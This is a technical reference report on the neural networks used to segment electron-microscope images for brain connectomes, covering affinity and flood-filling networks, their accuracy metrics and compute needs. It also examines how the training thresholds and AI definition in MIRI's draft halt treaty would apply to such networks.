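# Training Segmentation Models for Connectomics During a Halt on AI Development

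## Brain maps, image segmentation and a halt on AI

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses through which they pass signals to one another. Connectomics, the field that makes these maps, relies mostly on electron-microscope images, which are sharp enough to show single synapses. Microscopes now produce these images far faster than people can read them, so neural networks do most of the tracing and people correct the result. These networks are AI in the technical sense because they are programs whose parameters a computer has fitted to examples. A treaty or law that stopped AI development could therefore apply to them, even if its drafters weren't thinking of brain maps.

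### From tissue to wiring diagram

The map of a male fruit fly's nervous system that an international team published in September 2026 is a convenient example. Its preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), describes the whole process. The team dissected hundreds of five-day-old males, fixed and stained the tissue, examined 44 specimens by X-ray and kept the best one. Staining means soaking the tissue in heavy metals. The recipe in *Full reconstruction of large lobula plate tangential cells in Drosophila*, for instance, calls for compounds of osmium, uranium and lead, followed by embedding in hard resin. The metals collect in cell membranes and scatter electrons, so the outline of each cell shows up dark.

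The next step is slicing. A fly's nervous system is too large to image in one block by this method, so the team cut it into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Inside the microscope, an ion beam repeatedly shaved about 8 nanometres off the face of a slab, and the microscope imaged each fresh face. This took seven machines 13 months. Other laboratories cut all the slices first and image them afterwards. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, cut about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain into 27,972 sections of roughly 40 nanometres. People stood by in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the cutter before it ruined several sections in a row, because a thin branch is hard to trace across a gap.

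Software then aligns the separate images into a volume, a three-dimensional image made of voxels, the counterparts of pixels. For the mouse tissue, software fitted together about 95 million image tiles. The male fly volume has 160 trillion voxels, each 8 nanometres on a side.

Segmentation assigns every voxel in the greyscale volume to the cell it belongs to. A neural network learns to do this from ground truth, meaning voxels or neuron paths that people have labelled by hand. The network makes two kinds of mistake. A split error cuts one neuron into pieces, so synapses on a detached piece are no longer counted as part of that neuron. A merge error joins two neurons, which then appear in the map as one cell with the connections of both. People in the field commonly assume that merges take longer to repair, though *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation* (Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues,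 2022) notes that newer correction tools put this in doubt.

A first segmentation often leaves neurons in fragments, which agglomeration joins into larger pieces. In the methods that Sheridan and colleagues tested, software scores neighbouring fragments and joins them according to a threshold. Loosening the threshold leaves fewer splits within neurons but creates more false merges between them.

Humans do most of the proofreading, which corrects the remaining errors. Berg and colleagues' proofreaders first attached stray cell bodies to their neurons and split the worst merges. They then traced the main branches, attached smaller fragments to them, and checked whole neurons against others of the same type. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour at 44 years.

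Segmentation traces neurons but doesn't identify the connections between them, so other networks have to find the synapses. In the male fly, these networks detected 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites, and roughly four in five detections were correct. Further models marked cell nuclei and predicted which chemical each neuron releases. Anyone judging a licence application should expect that a laboratory that wants "a segmentation model" probably wants several networks, including some that do not segment neurons.

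The finished connectome is a graph that lists the neurons and the connections between them, and it is far smaller than the image data it comes from. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which covers about half of the central part of a fly's brain, reduced 26 trillion voxels to a graph of 26 megabytes. Even a finished connectome has gaps. Berg and colleagues believe they have essentially every traceable neuron in the male fly, 166,691 of them, but only about 40% of the detected synaptic connections have a traced neuron on both sides. Most of the others end on tiny unattached fragments, of which the dataset still holds more than 84 million.

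### How large the datasets are

The first connectome, published in 1986 after 16 years of work, mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm (Marini, 2024, *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*). The male fly connectome has about 550 times as many neurons, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the connectome of the whole female fly brain, which is slightly smaller.

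Two pieces of mammalian cortex have larger image datasets, but their maps are much further from finished. In the MICrONS mouse tissue, proofreaders had made more than a million edits by September 2024, but the MICrONS Consortium still described only a subset of the neurons as proofread. The other piece is H01, a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex that Harvard and Google researchers reconstructed. It contains 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, according to Mindplex's *AI-enhanced connectomics*. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* puts the current limit for imaging at this resolution at about one cubic millimetre.

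A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times that ceiling. Sheridan and colleagues expect it to need about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) of images. *On human nanoscale synaptome* reaches the same number by scaling up from MICrONS, at 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) per cubic millimetre. At a coarser resolution, with 18-nanometre voxels, *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) gets 85.7 petabytes, about a twelfth as much. Marini's article for Google gives an even lower figure for the whole mouse brain, 20,000 to 30,000 terabytes, but this is probably the figure for the hippocampus, Google's actual target. The same article puts the hippocampus at 2–3% of the brain, and 2–3% of an exabyte is exactly that range.

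| Tissue | Neurons or cells | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 neurons | terabytes | Marini |
| Female fly, brain | 139,255 neurons | about 106 terabytes | Dorkenwald and colleagues; *On human nanoscale synaptome* |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 neurons | 160 trillion voxels | Berg and colleagues |
| MICrONS, mouse cortex, about 1 mm³ | over 200,000 cells | 2 petabytes | MICrONS Consortium |
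| H01, human cortex, 1 mm³ | 57,000 cells | 1.4 petabytes | Mindplex |
| Whole mouse brain (estimate) | about 100 million neurons | about 1 exabyte | neurons as in the text below; images Sheridan and colleagues |

The mouse brain has a thousand times as many neurons as the fly brain (100 million against 100,000, according to VentureBeat), but the ratio of image data is larger. At one byte per voxel, the male fly volume is 160 terabytes, and an exabyte for the mouse is about 6,000 times that (a calculation for this reference). The image ratio is the better guide to computing needs because a network has to process voxels, however few neurons they contain.

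### Why people cannot trace it all by hand

Tracing speed depends on the animal and the method. The quick method is to click along the middle of a neurite (any branch of a neuron), which records its path but not its outline. Sheridan and colleagues report that this takes 1 to 2 hours per millimetre in mouse tissue and 4 to 13 hours in the adult fly, whose branches are harder to follow. Colouring in the full outline, as a segmentation network does, is far slower, and *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* puts it at 200 to 400 hours per millimetre.

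Sheridan and colleagues estimate that a fly brain of 100,000 neurons would take about 125 years of manual effort. They do not show the calculation, and the figure looks too low if it means ordinary working years. Dorkenwald and colleagues measured about 149 metres of neurite in the female fly brain. At 4 to 13 hours per millimetre, tracing it would take 0.6 to 1.9 million hours, or 300 to 970 person-years of 2,000 hours each (a calculation for this reference). The 125 years fall within this range only if they mean tracing day and night, which would equal about 550 person-years. On either reading, manual tracing takes far more work than proofreading a network's segmentation, which took about 33 person-years for the same brain.

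A large enough team could conceivably trace a fly's brain by hand, but a mouse's would take far more work. *SynEM* estimates that one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains at least 4 kilometres of axons, the branches that carry a neuron's output, and about 1 kilometre of dendritic shafts, the main branches that receive input. Tracing 5 kilometres at 1 to 2 hours per millimetre would take 5 to 10 million hours, or 2,500 to 5,000 person-years. If the rest of the brain were as dense as cortex (a crude assumption), tracing all 500 cubic millimetres would take more than a million person-years.

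Automatic segmentation has moved the bottleneck to proofreading, where people find and fix the errors that the network makes. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, call proofreading the dominant cost of the whole process. A better network leaves fewer errors to correct, which is the main practical reason to want new networks when working ones already exist.

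### Training, inference and FLOP

Proposals to restrict AI often count how much computing is used, so some terms need defining first. Training fits a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to data. Inference runs the finished network on new data without changing the parameters. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. A training run's total FLOP measures how much computing it used.

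A toy network could read a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels and output a score for whether the middle voxel lies on a cell membrane. It would multiply each of the 27 brightness values by a weight, add up the products and add a constant. The network would have 28 parameters (the 27 weights and the constant), and scoring each voxel would take 27 multiplications and 27 additions, or 54 FLOP.

Suppose people label a million voxels as ground truth. In training, the computer scores a voxel, compares the score with the label and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. Scoring takes 54 FLOP and the adjustment about twice that (a common rule of thumb), so each training step takes about 162 FLOP. A hundred passes over the million voxels take 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Inference on the male fly's 160 trillion voxels, at 54 FLOP each, takes 8.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 500,000 times as much as training.

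Real segmentation networks have far more than 28 parameters, and their ratio of inference to training will differ from the toy model's. Still, a network trains on a small sample labeled by people and then has to run over the whole dataset, so inference can easily use more compute than training. A cap on training FLOP and a cap on the number of chips a laboratory may run would therefore constrain a brain-mapping project at quite different points.

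### What a halt would mean for brain maps

Some people who want general AI stopped want brain mapping to continue because they hope for whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Dorkenwald and colleagues list simulation among the original motives of connectomics. The argument is roughly that a halt gives people time, and emulation is one of the things worth doing with it, since an emulated human mind would start out with human motives, whereas nobody can yet be sure what motives training gives an AI. Mapping brains is slow, so stopping it together with AI would waste much of the time gained. However, a wiring diagram falls well short of an emulation (the female fly map, for example, leaves out electrical synapses), and a detailed understanding of brains might also help people design more capable AI. Ordinary neuroscience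 is another reason to continue mapping. Groups have published hundreds of neuroscience papers that build on the 2020 fly map, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*.

In this report, a halt is a binding, enforced stop on the development of more capable general AI, meaning systems that can do almost any intellectual task. A company's promise to slow down would not count, because the company could withdraw it. No halt is in force as of December 2026. There are only proposals, including a draft treaty that the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, published in November 2025. Such proposals can include carve-outs, which are written exceptions for named activities.

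The first question for connectomics is whether anyone may train new segmentation models during a halt, or whether laboratories must rely on frozen models, which they trained beforehand and use without further training. The male fly project gives some reason to doubt that frozen models would always be enough. Berg and colleagues had to train a separate model to tell muscle from nerve cord. Their synapse detector also missed many synapses in one part of the visual system, where the sending sites have a different shape, until they trained it on examples from there.

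If new training is allowed, a licence has to set limits meant to keep each model narrow, able to do one kind of task and hard to adapt to unrelated ones. The obvious candidates are restrictions on a model's training data, size, architecture and output.

How much those limits would delay the work depends partly on which brain is being mapped. A restriction that makes a network slightly worse adds split and merge errors, which people have to correct. That might mean some extra years of labour for a fly, but for a mouse it could determine whether the project is possible at all. Collins and colleagues hold that whole mammalian brains will need fully automatic segmentation, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

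## How the segmentation networks work and are trained

Most segmentation networks in connectomics are either affinity networks or flood-filling networks. An affinity network scores whether each pair of neighbouring voxels lies in the same cell, and ordinary software then groups the voxels into neurons. A flood-filling network starts from a single voxel, grows one neuron outwards from it, and then moves on to the next. *NeuroMamba* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the affinity approach as the predominant one and notes that it takes less computing.

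Both families mostly use convolutional networks, which slide small filters of learned weights across the image. The toy network in the previous section had one filter of 3 × 3 × 3 weights. A real network has many layers, each with many filters. Each layer after the first applies its filters to the previous layer's output, so the later layers can respond to shapes as well as brightness.

### Affinity networks

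An affinity is a number between 0 and 1 for a pair of adjacent voxels. In the ground truth it is 1 if people assigned both voxels to the same cell, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs three affinities per voxel, one for its neighbour along each of the x, y and z axes. Affinities can place a boundary between two touching voxels even where two thin neurites press together so closely that no voxel between them is clearly membrane. Labelling each voxel as membrane or not would be simpler, but it can miss these boundaries.

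Sheridan and colleagues predict affinities with a 3D U-Net. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image in stages, so a filter in the deeper layers covers a wide stretch of tissue. The second half enlarges the result back to full size, and shortcuts between the halves carry the fine detail across. The affinities predicted at a voxel can then depend on both the exact position of the nearest membrane and the wider shape of the neurite. In the simplest version, training minimises the mean squared difference between the predicted and true affinities.

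The remaining steps need no neural network. Mohinta, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues (2026), in *Catena*, set them out as follows:

1. The software applies a threshold to the affinities, which leaves a mask of voxels that lie inside cells.
2. For every voxel in the mask, it computes the distance to the nearest edge of the mask. Places where this distance peaks tend to lie in the middle of a neurite, and they become seeds.
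3. A watershed algorithm grows a region around each seed until neighbouring regions meet. These regions, called supervoxels, are small fragments of neuron.
4. The software builds a graph with a node for each supervoxel and an edge between each pair that touch. The predicted affinities determine the score of each edge.
5. Agglomeration joins pairs in order of score, highest first, and stops at a set threshold.

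Suppose supervoxels A, B and C lie in a row, with a score of 0.9 between A and B and 0.6 between B and C. A threshold of 0.7 gives two objects, AB and C, and a threshold of 0.5 gives one. The lower threshold creates a merge error if C belongs to a different neuron, while the higher one leaves a split error if C belongs to the same neuron. People can't tell which threshold is better from the scores alone, so they try several on neurons they have already traced by hand. For the largest dataset in their study, Sheridan and colleagues used 12 such neurons with a total length of 13.5 mm.

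One weakness of this design is that a standard loss (the number that training minimises) doesn't reflect how much each error affects the grouping, because it gives every voxel the same weight. A hole of a few voxels in a membrane barely changes the loss but can join two neurons, while thousands of slightly misplaced voxels along a correct boundary leave the wiring diagram unchanged. Some groups therefore train with a loss called MALIS, which penalises the affinities that determine whether two voxels end up connected. Sheridan and colleagues included it among the alternatives in their comparison.

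### Flood-filling networks

*Flood-Filling Networks* (Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues, 2016) moved the grouping into the network. Its network has two input channels, the greyscale image and a mask that gives the current probability that each voxel belongs to the neuron being traced. The network outputs an updated mask of the same size. The software feeds this mask back in at the next step, so the network can extend a neuron it has already partly filled.

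The network processes a window of 33 × 33 × 17 voxels at a time. The zebra finch tissue in the 2016 experiments had voxels of 10 × 10 × 20 nanometres, so the window was roughly a cube, about a third of a micrometre on each side. The network is a plain stack of at least 17 convolutional layers with 3 × 3 × 3 filters, and shortcuts that skip over pairs of layers. Unlike a U-Net, it never shrinks the image. Each layer passes information only one voxel further, so the stack needs about 17 layers for the edge of the window to affect the result at the centre. In the team's trials, shallower networks did worse and deeper ones did no better.

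Such a network is tiny by the standards of modern AI. If each layer produces 32 feature maps (an assumption), a typical layer has 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 × 32, or about 27,600 weights, and 17 layers have a little under half a million parameters. Doubling the number of feature maps would bring the total to about 1.8 million. (These are calculations for this reference.)

#### A short trace by hand

The software chooses seeds, the points where tracing begins, by running a simple edge filter over the image and picking points as far as possible from any suspected boundary. It sets the mask to 0.95 at the seed and 0.05 everywhere else, then runs the network once on the window around the seed.

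The software then chooses where to move the window. It examines the six faces of a box around the current centre, which lie 8 voxels away in x and y and 4 voxels away in z. On each face it finds the voxel with the highest mask value, and if that value is at least 0.9, it adds the voxel to a queue of places to visit. It also divides the volume into cells of 8 × 8 × 4 voxels and never visits the same cell twice.

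The neurite in the table runs roughly along the x axis. The mask values are invented, and faces not listed have values below 0.3.

| Move | Centre of window | Highest values on the faces | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0), the seed | 0.97 at (8, 1, 0); 0.93 at (−8, 0, 0) | (8, 1, 0), (−8, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (8, 1, 0) | 0.96 at (0, 1, 0), cell already visited; 0.94 at (16, 2, 1) | (−8, 0, 0), (16, 2, 1) |
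| 3 | (−8, 0, 0) | 0.95 at (0, 0, 0), cell already visited; 0.41 at (−16, 0, 1) | (16, 2, 1) |
| 4 | (16, 2, 1) | 0.95 at (8, 2, 1), cell already visited; 0.62 at (24, 3, 1) | empty |

After the fourth move the queue is empty and tracing stops. Every voxel with a mask value of at least 0.9 becomes part of the finished object. Suppose the real neurite continues past x = 24, through a blurred stretch of the image. A value of 0.62 fails the 0.9 rule, so a later seed on the far side will start a separate object, causing a split error.

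Another rule makes merge errors less likely. The windows overlap, so the network scores most voxels several times. After a voxel's first score, the software replaces its value with each new prediction, unless the current value is below 0.5 and the prediction is higher. For example, if a voxel across a membrane from our neurite scores 0.30 on the first move and the network predicts 0.85 for it on the second, it stays at 0.30. However, a voxel wrongly rejected early on stays rejected, so the rule also causes some split errors.

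Each step along x covers 80 nanometres, so following a millimetre of neurite takes about 12,500 steps (calculated for this reference). The software also has to repeat this for every neurite that passes through the same window, typically two or three in this tissue. Flood-filling therefore takes far more computing than affinity prediction.

### Training on 33 blocks of songbird brain

The training tissue came from Area X of a zebra finch brain. People labelled every neurite in 33 small blocks, of which 29 were cubes 150 voxels on a side and four measured 256 × 256 × 128 voxels. Together the blocks hold about 131 million voxels, or one in 3,800 of the dataset's roughly 500 billion (this report's calculation).

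For each training example, the software cut a piece of 49 × 49 × 25 voxels out of a labelled block, just large enough for the window to move one step in any direction. The target was the neurite that covered the central voxel. Its voxels got the value 0.95 and all others got 0.05. Januszewski and colleagues avoided 1 and 0 because those targets would push the network's internal values towards infinity. The software then traced the neurite as described above, computed the loss after every move of the window, and adjusted the weights.

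The loss adds up an error for each of the 18,513 voxels in the window:

L = −Σ [m log v + (1 − m) log(1 − v)]

Here m is a voxel's target value and v is the network's prediction. For a voxel inside the neurite, with m = 0.95, a prediction of 0.9 contributes 0.22 to the loss and a prediction of 0.2 contributes 1.54. This loss also weights all voxels equally, but each example concerns a single neurite and the network works from its own earlier output. If the mask leaks into a neighbouring cell, the leak and the loss both grow with the next move, which gives training a stronger signal about merges than a boundary map would.

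Most randomly chosen voxels lie in thick branches, so random sampling gave too few examples of thin ones. The team sorted the examples into 17 classes by how much of the piece the target filled, then drew equally from each class. This gave the network many more examples of axons and of the narrow necks that attach dendritic spines (small outgrowths that receive synapses) to their branches.

Training ran on 32 Nvidia K40 chips. The team saved a copy of the weights every hour, tested each copy on neurites traced by people, and stopped when the scores no longer improved. Accuracy varied a lot from one copy to the next, and the team listed fixing this as a high priority. Anyone licensing a trained network should therefore specify which copy of the weights they mean.

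### Accuracy in 2016 and 2018

In the 2016 test, people traced the midlines of 221 neurite fragments in a block of 520 × 520 × 256 voxels. The traces totaled about 1 mm and were divided into 5,234 short edges. An edge counted as correct if both its ends fell in the same object and that object touched no other traced neurite. The rival pipeline combined an affinity network, a watershed step, and one of two trained agglomeration programs, GALA or CELIS.

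| Method | Correct edges | Merged edges | Split edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity network and watershed | 87.7% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| The same with GALA | 96.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| The same with CELIS | 93.2% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Flood-filling network | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The remaining edges had an end that fell in no object. Flood-filling got 1.5% of edges wrong, compared with 3.7% for the best competing method, and made no merge errors. These error rates are probably somewhat too low for every method, because the team reported the setting of each method that scored best on the test block itself. A millimetre of neurite is also too little to estimate the rate of rare merge errors.

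Januszewski, Kornfeld and colleagues (2018), in *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks*, ran a larger test on 97 mm of traced neurite from the same bird. They reported only four mergers and a mean error-free path of 1.1 mm, about ten times longer than earlier methods had achieved on the dataset. Jain and Januszewski (2018), in *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude*, call this path measure expected run length. It is the average distance a neuron can be followed from a random point on a random neuron before meeting an error.

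That accuracy is good, but the segmentation still needs proofreading. Four mergers in 97 mm is one per 24 mm. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds at least 5 kilometres of neurite, so the same rate would give around 200,000 mergers. This is a crude calculation made for this reference, since the tissue is different.

Researchers also soon stopped relying on a single network for everything. *Flood-Filling Networks* presented the method as a replacement for multi-step pipelines, but *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes a later reconstruction that ran in two stages. Flood-filling first produced fragments with almost no false mergers, and agglomeration then joined them. To make the fragments more reliable, the team combined two independent segmentations by consensus, keeping voxels together only if both segmentations did. They used a different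 set of network weights where image quality was poor, and a separate classifier to identify tissue types such as myelin, the fatty sheath around some axons.

### Local shape descriptors

Sheridan and colleagues tried to close the accuracy gap by improving affinity networks. They thought that a network trained only on boundaries can score well using just a few voxels around each membrane, but then fails where the membrane is faint. Such places are rare enough to hardly affect the training loss, but a large volume contains enough of them to cause many errors.

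They gave the network an additional task during training. For every voxel, it had to predict ten numbers, the local shape descriptor, about the part of the neuron that lies within a small ball around the voxel:

- the size of that part (one number);
- the offset from the voxel to the part's centre of mass (three numbers);
- the covariance of its coordinates, which describes how elongated it is and in which direction (six numbers).

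The software computes the correct values from the existing labels, so nobody has to annotate anything new. A network can't predict a neurite's centre of mass from a few voxels of membrane, so it has to use its whole input. Researchers hoped that learning to do this would also improve the affinities.

The team tested several versions. In one, a single U-Net predicted both affinities and descriptors. In the most accurate version on the zebra finch data, one U-Net predicted the descriptors, and a second U-Net predicted affinities from those descriptors and the raw image. To check whether the benefit came from having two networks rather than from the shape task, the team fed a second network affinities instead of descriptors. This did no better than a single plain network, which is decent evidence that the shape information matters.

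The comparison covered three datasets: a large block of zebra finch brain and two fly datasets, called HEMI-BRAIN and FIB-25. Training used 33, eight and four labelled blocks respectively. Descriptors consistently improved on the other affinity methods. On the full zebra finch region, the best descriptor network and flood-filling came out as follows (the split part is a subtraction for this reference):

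| Measure | Best descriptor network | Flood-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Variation of information (lower is better) | 2.239 | 2.256 |
| of which merges | 1.436 | 1.118 |
| of which splits | 0.803 | 1.138 |
| Expected run length (higher is better) | 13.5 µm | 16.7 µm |

The descriptor network is very slightly better on one measure and about a fifth worse on the other. Sheridan and colleagues also estimate that it needs about a hundred times less computation.

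#### Why the two measures disagree

Variation of information is the sum of two uncertainties about a random point on the traced neurons. The split part is the uncertainty about which fragment the point lies in, given its true neuron, and the merge part is the uncertainty about its true neuron, given the fragment. Errors count in proportion to how much neurite they affect. Under expected run length, by contrast, a neuron counts as entirely wrong if it contains even a small piece of another one.

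A made-up example with two neurons, A and B, each 1,000 micrometres long, shows how far apart the measures can be:

| Segmentation | Variation of information | Expected run length |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 bits | 1,000 µm |
| B cut into two equal halves | 0.50 bits | 750 µm |
| A 10 µm twig of B attached to A | 0.08 bits | 490 µm |

Variation of information penalizes the stray twig less than the other error, but expected run length penalizes it more. In the bird data, the descriptor network made fewer splits but more merges than the flood-filling network, so it had a lower expected run length.

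For a licence, the better measure is the one that more closely tracks hours of correction. Sheridan and colleagues favour variation of information. They built a third measure, which counts the joins and cuts a proofreader would need to fix a segmentation, and it ranked the methods in mostly the same order as variation of information. Their argument seems reasonable, but they could compute the count only on the three smallest regions of the bird data. They couldn't compute it for flood-filling at all, because it requires the graph of supervoxels and they had only a finished flood-filling segmentation. If merges do take much longer to fix than splits, the case for expected run length is stronger.

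The 2018 paper reported a flood-filling score of 1.1 mm on 97 mm of test neurite. Sheridan and colleagues found 16.7 micrometres, 66 times less, on what appears to be the same test set of 50 neurons, and their paper does not explain the difference. The way mergers are scored is unlikely to account for it alone. If the 50 neurons are treated as equally long, four mergers among them would add only about 0.2 bits to variation of information (a calculation for this reference), but the segmentation that Sheridan and colleagues scored has a merge part of 1.118. They probably scored a different version of the segmentation from the one behind the 2018 figures. They say that they lacked the computing power and expertise to reproduce flood-filling, and that better flood-filling segmentations probably existed by then.

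Run lengths from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a licence that sets a minimum run length should name the test neurons and the scoring software. The size of the test region also matters, because Sheridan and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on regions up to 54 micrometres across did not predict their ranking on larger ones. All the methods also did substantially worse without a mask that excluded cell bodies, blood vessels and myelin.

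### Which networks produced the large maps

The best-known datasets divide evenly between the two families.

| Dataset | Network family |
|---|---|
| FlyWire, the map of the female fly brain | Affinity network, watershed and agglomeration |
| MICrONS, mouse cortex | Affinity network, watershed and agglomeration |
| H01, human cortex | Flood-filling network and agglomeration |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | Flood-filling network and agglomeration |

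The choice of network depends more on the laboratory than on the tissue. Sebastian Seung's group at Princeton and its associates segmented the images for FlyWire and MICrONS, while Google segmented H01 and the male fly. Each family of networks has segmented both fly and mammalian tissue. Flood-filling has also worked on images of thin cut sections, as in H01, and on images of a surface milled away by an ion beam, as in the male fly.

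The female fly brain has a segmentation from each family, because Google had run flood-filling on the same images before FlyWire. According to Sheridan and colleagues, Google's segmentation cut the time needed to trace a neuron by a factor of 5.4 to 11.6. These projects show that a halt that left only one family available would not rule out maps of this size. The projects differed in image quality, funding and the amount of proofreading, so their results don't establish that the families are equally good.

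### PATHFINDER

Most of the remaining errors are hard to fix by looking at a small window of the image. Where an axon becomes very thin or a section is damaged, the local image may fit several continuations equally well. Human proofreaders often settle such cases by zooming out and checking whether the whole cell looks like a neuron.

PATHFINDER, a system from 2025, automates part of this check. Januszewski, Templier and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, describe three stages:

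1. An improved flood-filling network segments the volume into fragments.
2. Another model proposes ways to join the fragments into longer pieces.
3. A further model judges whether the resulting shapes are plausible for a neuron, and the system uses its scores to choose among the proposals.

The shape model can catch errors that look fine up close. For example, two axons that touch where they cross may look continuous in a small window, but joining them produces an X-shaped object, and axons normally fork in a Y. An object with two cell bodies is almost certainly two neurons. Ordinary agglomeration scores one contact at a time, so it cannot use this kind of evidence directly.

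The team tested the system on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex. An ion beam thinned the tissue, and a microscope with many electron beams imaged it. Axons are a demanding test because they are long and thin and break easily in a segmentation. The error rate was about ten times lower than the previous state of the art. From this, the team calculated that proofreaders could check up to 84 times as much neurite as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed.

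The tenfold drop in errors is the better supported of the two results. The factor of 84 is an upper figure, and its baseline is an earlier estimate, not a timed test of proofreaders using the old method on the same tissue. It also comes from one volume and one imaging method. Still, even a fraction of that gain would matter more than most of the differences between networks described so far. A laboratory limited to the networks of 2018 would have missed it, so the result bears directly on whether frozen models are good enough.

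Only PATHFINDER's first stage is segmentation in the strict sense. Its shape model learns from the shapes of real or synthetic neurons as well as from images. A licence that covered only networks that take microscope images and output voxel labels might exclude the shape model, which makes the system better.

### Designs from 2026

Research on affinity networks continues, and some of it uses ideas from language models. NeuroMamba, which Jiang and colleagues published in January 2026, adds modules of an architecture called Mamba to a U-shaped network. Mamba processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the sequence's length. Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, compare every element with every other, which takes too much computation for the hundreds of thousands of voxels in a block. They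 therefore have to divide the block into patches, which loses fine detail in the membranes. NeuroMamba flattens the whole block into a sequence of voxels, processes it in several directions, and combines the result with the output of conventional filters. The network still outputs three affinities per voxel, and standard software still groups the voxels.

The model has 2.1 million parameters and was trained on a single Nvidia V100 chip. On one fly dataset, CREMI-A, its score on a standard measure of segmentation error was about 22% lower than that of the best of nine other networks. The largest network in the test, with 115 million parameters, had the highest error. Jiang and colleagues note that transformer-based networks like that one usually need extensive pre-training on large datasets, so the comparison may understate how well they can perform.

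NeuroMamba had the lowest error in most of the tests, but the comparison did not include flood-filling. The test volumes were also small. The largest measured about 25 × 25 × 9 micrometres, roughly a thirtieth of the volume of the 54-micrometre region at which Sheridan and colleagues still found rankings unreliable (a calculation for this reference). These tests are too limited to show whether NeuroMamba would save proofreaders time on a whole brain.

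Catena, released in September 2026, is a software suite that uses an existing method, local shape descriptors, for segmentation. Mohinta and colleagues rewrote the method in current software so that laboratories can maintain and retrain it. Other networks in the suite find synapses, outline mitochondria, locate microtubules (thin structural tubes inside neurites) and predict which chemical a neuron releases. The paper reports no new accuracy scores. Catena would be useful during a halt because Mohinta and colleagues published the trained weights and the training data, so a laboratory can run the networks as they are or fine-tune them (continue their training on a small set of new labels) for tissue that looks different. A rule that allowed only frozen models would prohibit this fine-tuning.

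## What the proposed halts would permit

The most detailed halt proposal would let a laboratory train a small segmentation network without permission. The laboratory would need permission if the training run were unusually large or if the laboratory owned more than about two servers' worth of AI chips. The proposal could also restrict the laboratory's research if it improved AI methods in general.

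The proposal is a draft treaty that MIRI's governance team published, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team presents the treaty as an illustration and calls its numbers guesses. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the halt through an Executive Council, which would at first have only those two members, and an agency called the Coalition Technical Body.

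### Would a segmentation network count as AI?

Article II of the MIRI draft agreement defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action, including systems that learn from experience and improve. A segmentation network fits this definition because it learns from labelled voxels.

Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad. They want a refined version to exclude obviously safe systems, and they give spellcheck and image recognition as examples. Segmentation is a kind of image recognition, so an applicant could cite this remark. However, it appears only in the commentary, and the definition has no such exception. Until the text changes, a laboratory should assume that the treaty covers its networks.

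The definition of a training run is also broad, covering any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning. It extends to large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which a laboratory trains many versions of a network with different settings and keeps the best one. The whole search appears to count as one run, so twenty trial networks at 10²¹ FLOP each would add up to 2 × 10²² FLOP. Laboratories also have to convert their operation counts to 16-bit equivalents if that gives a higher total, so a network trained in 32-bit arithmetic would presumably count about double.

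### The training thresholds

Article IV sorts training runs by total FLOP:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring, approved techniques only |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is slightly below the computing used to train strong language models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower limit is high enough that a hobbyist would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips at full speed would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Real training runs reach only part of a chip's full speed, so both would take longer. Published segmentation networks seem to fall well below the lower limit. NeuroMamba, for instance, trained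 on one V100 chip, which would need about two and a half years at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP (a calculation for this reference).

The draft would therefore let laboratories both use and fine-tune networks from before the halt. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, for which the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. Below 10²² FLOP, fine-tuning is as unrestricted as any other training. A laboratory could adapt Catena's published weights to a new kind of tissue without a licence if it followed the separate rules on chips and research.

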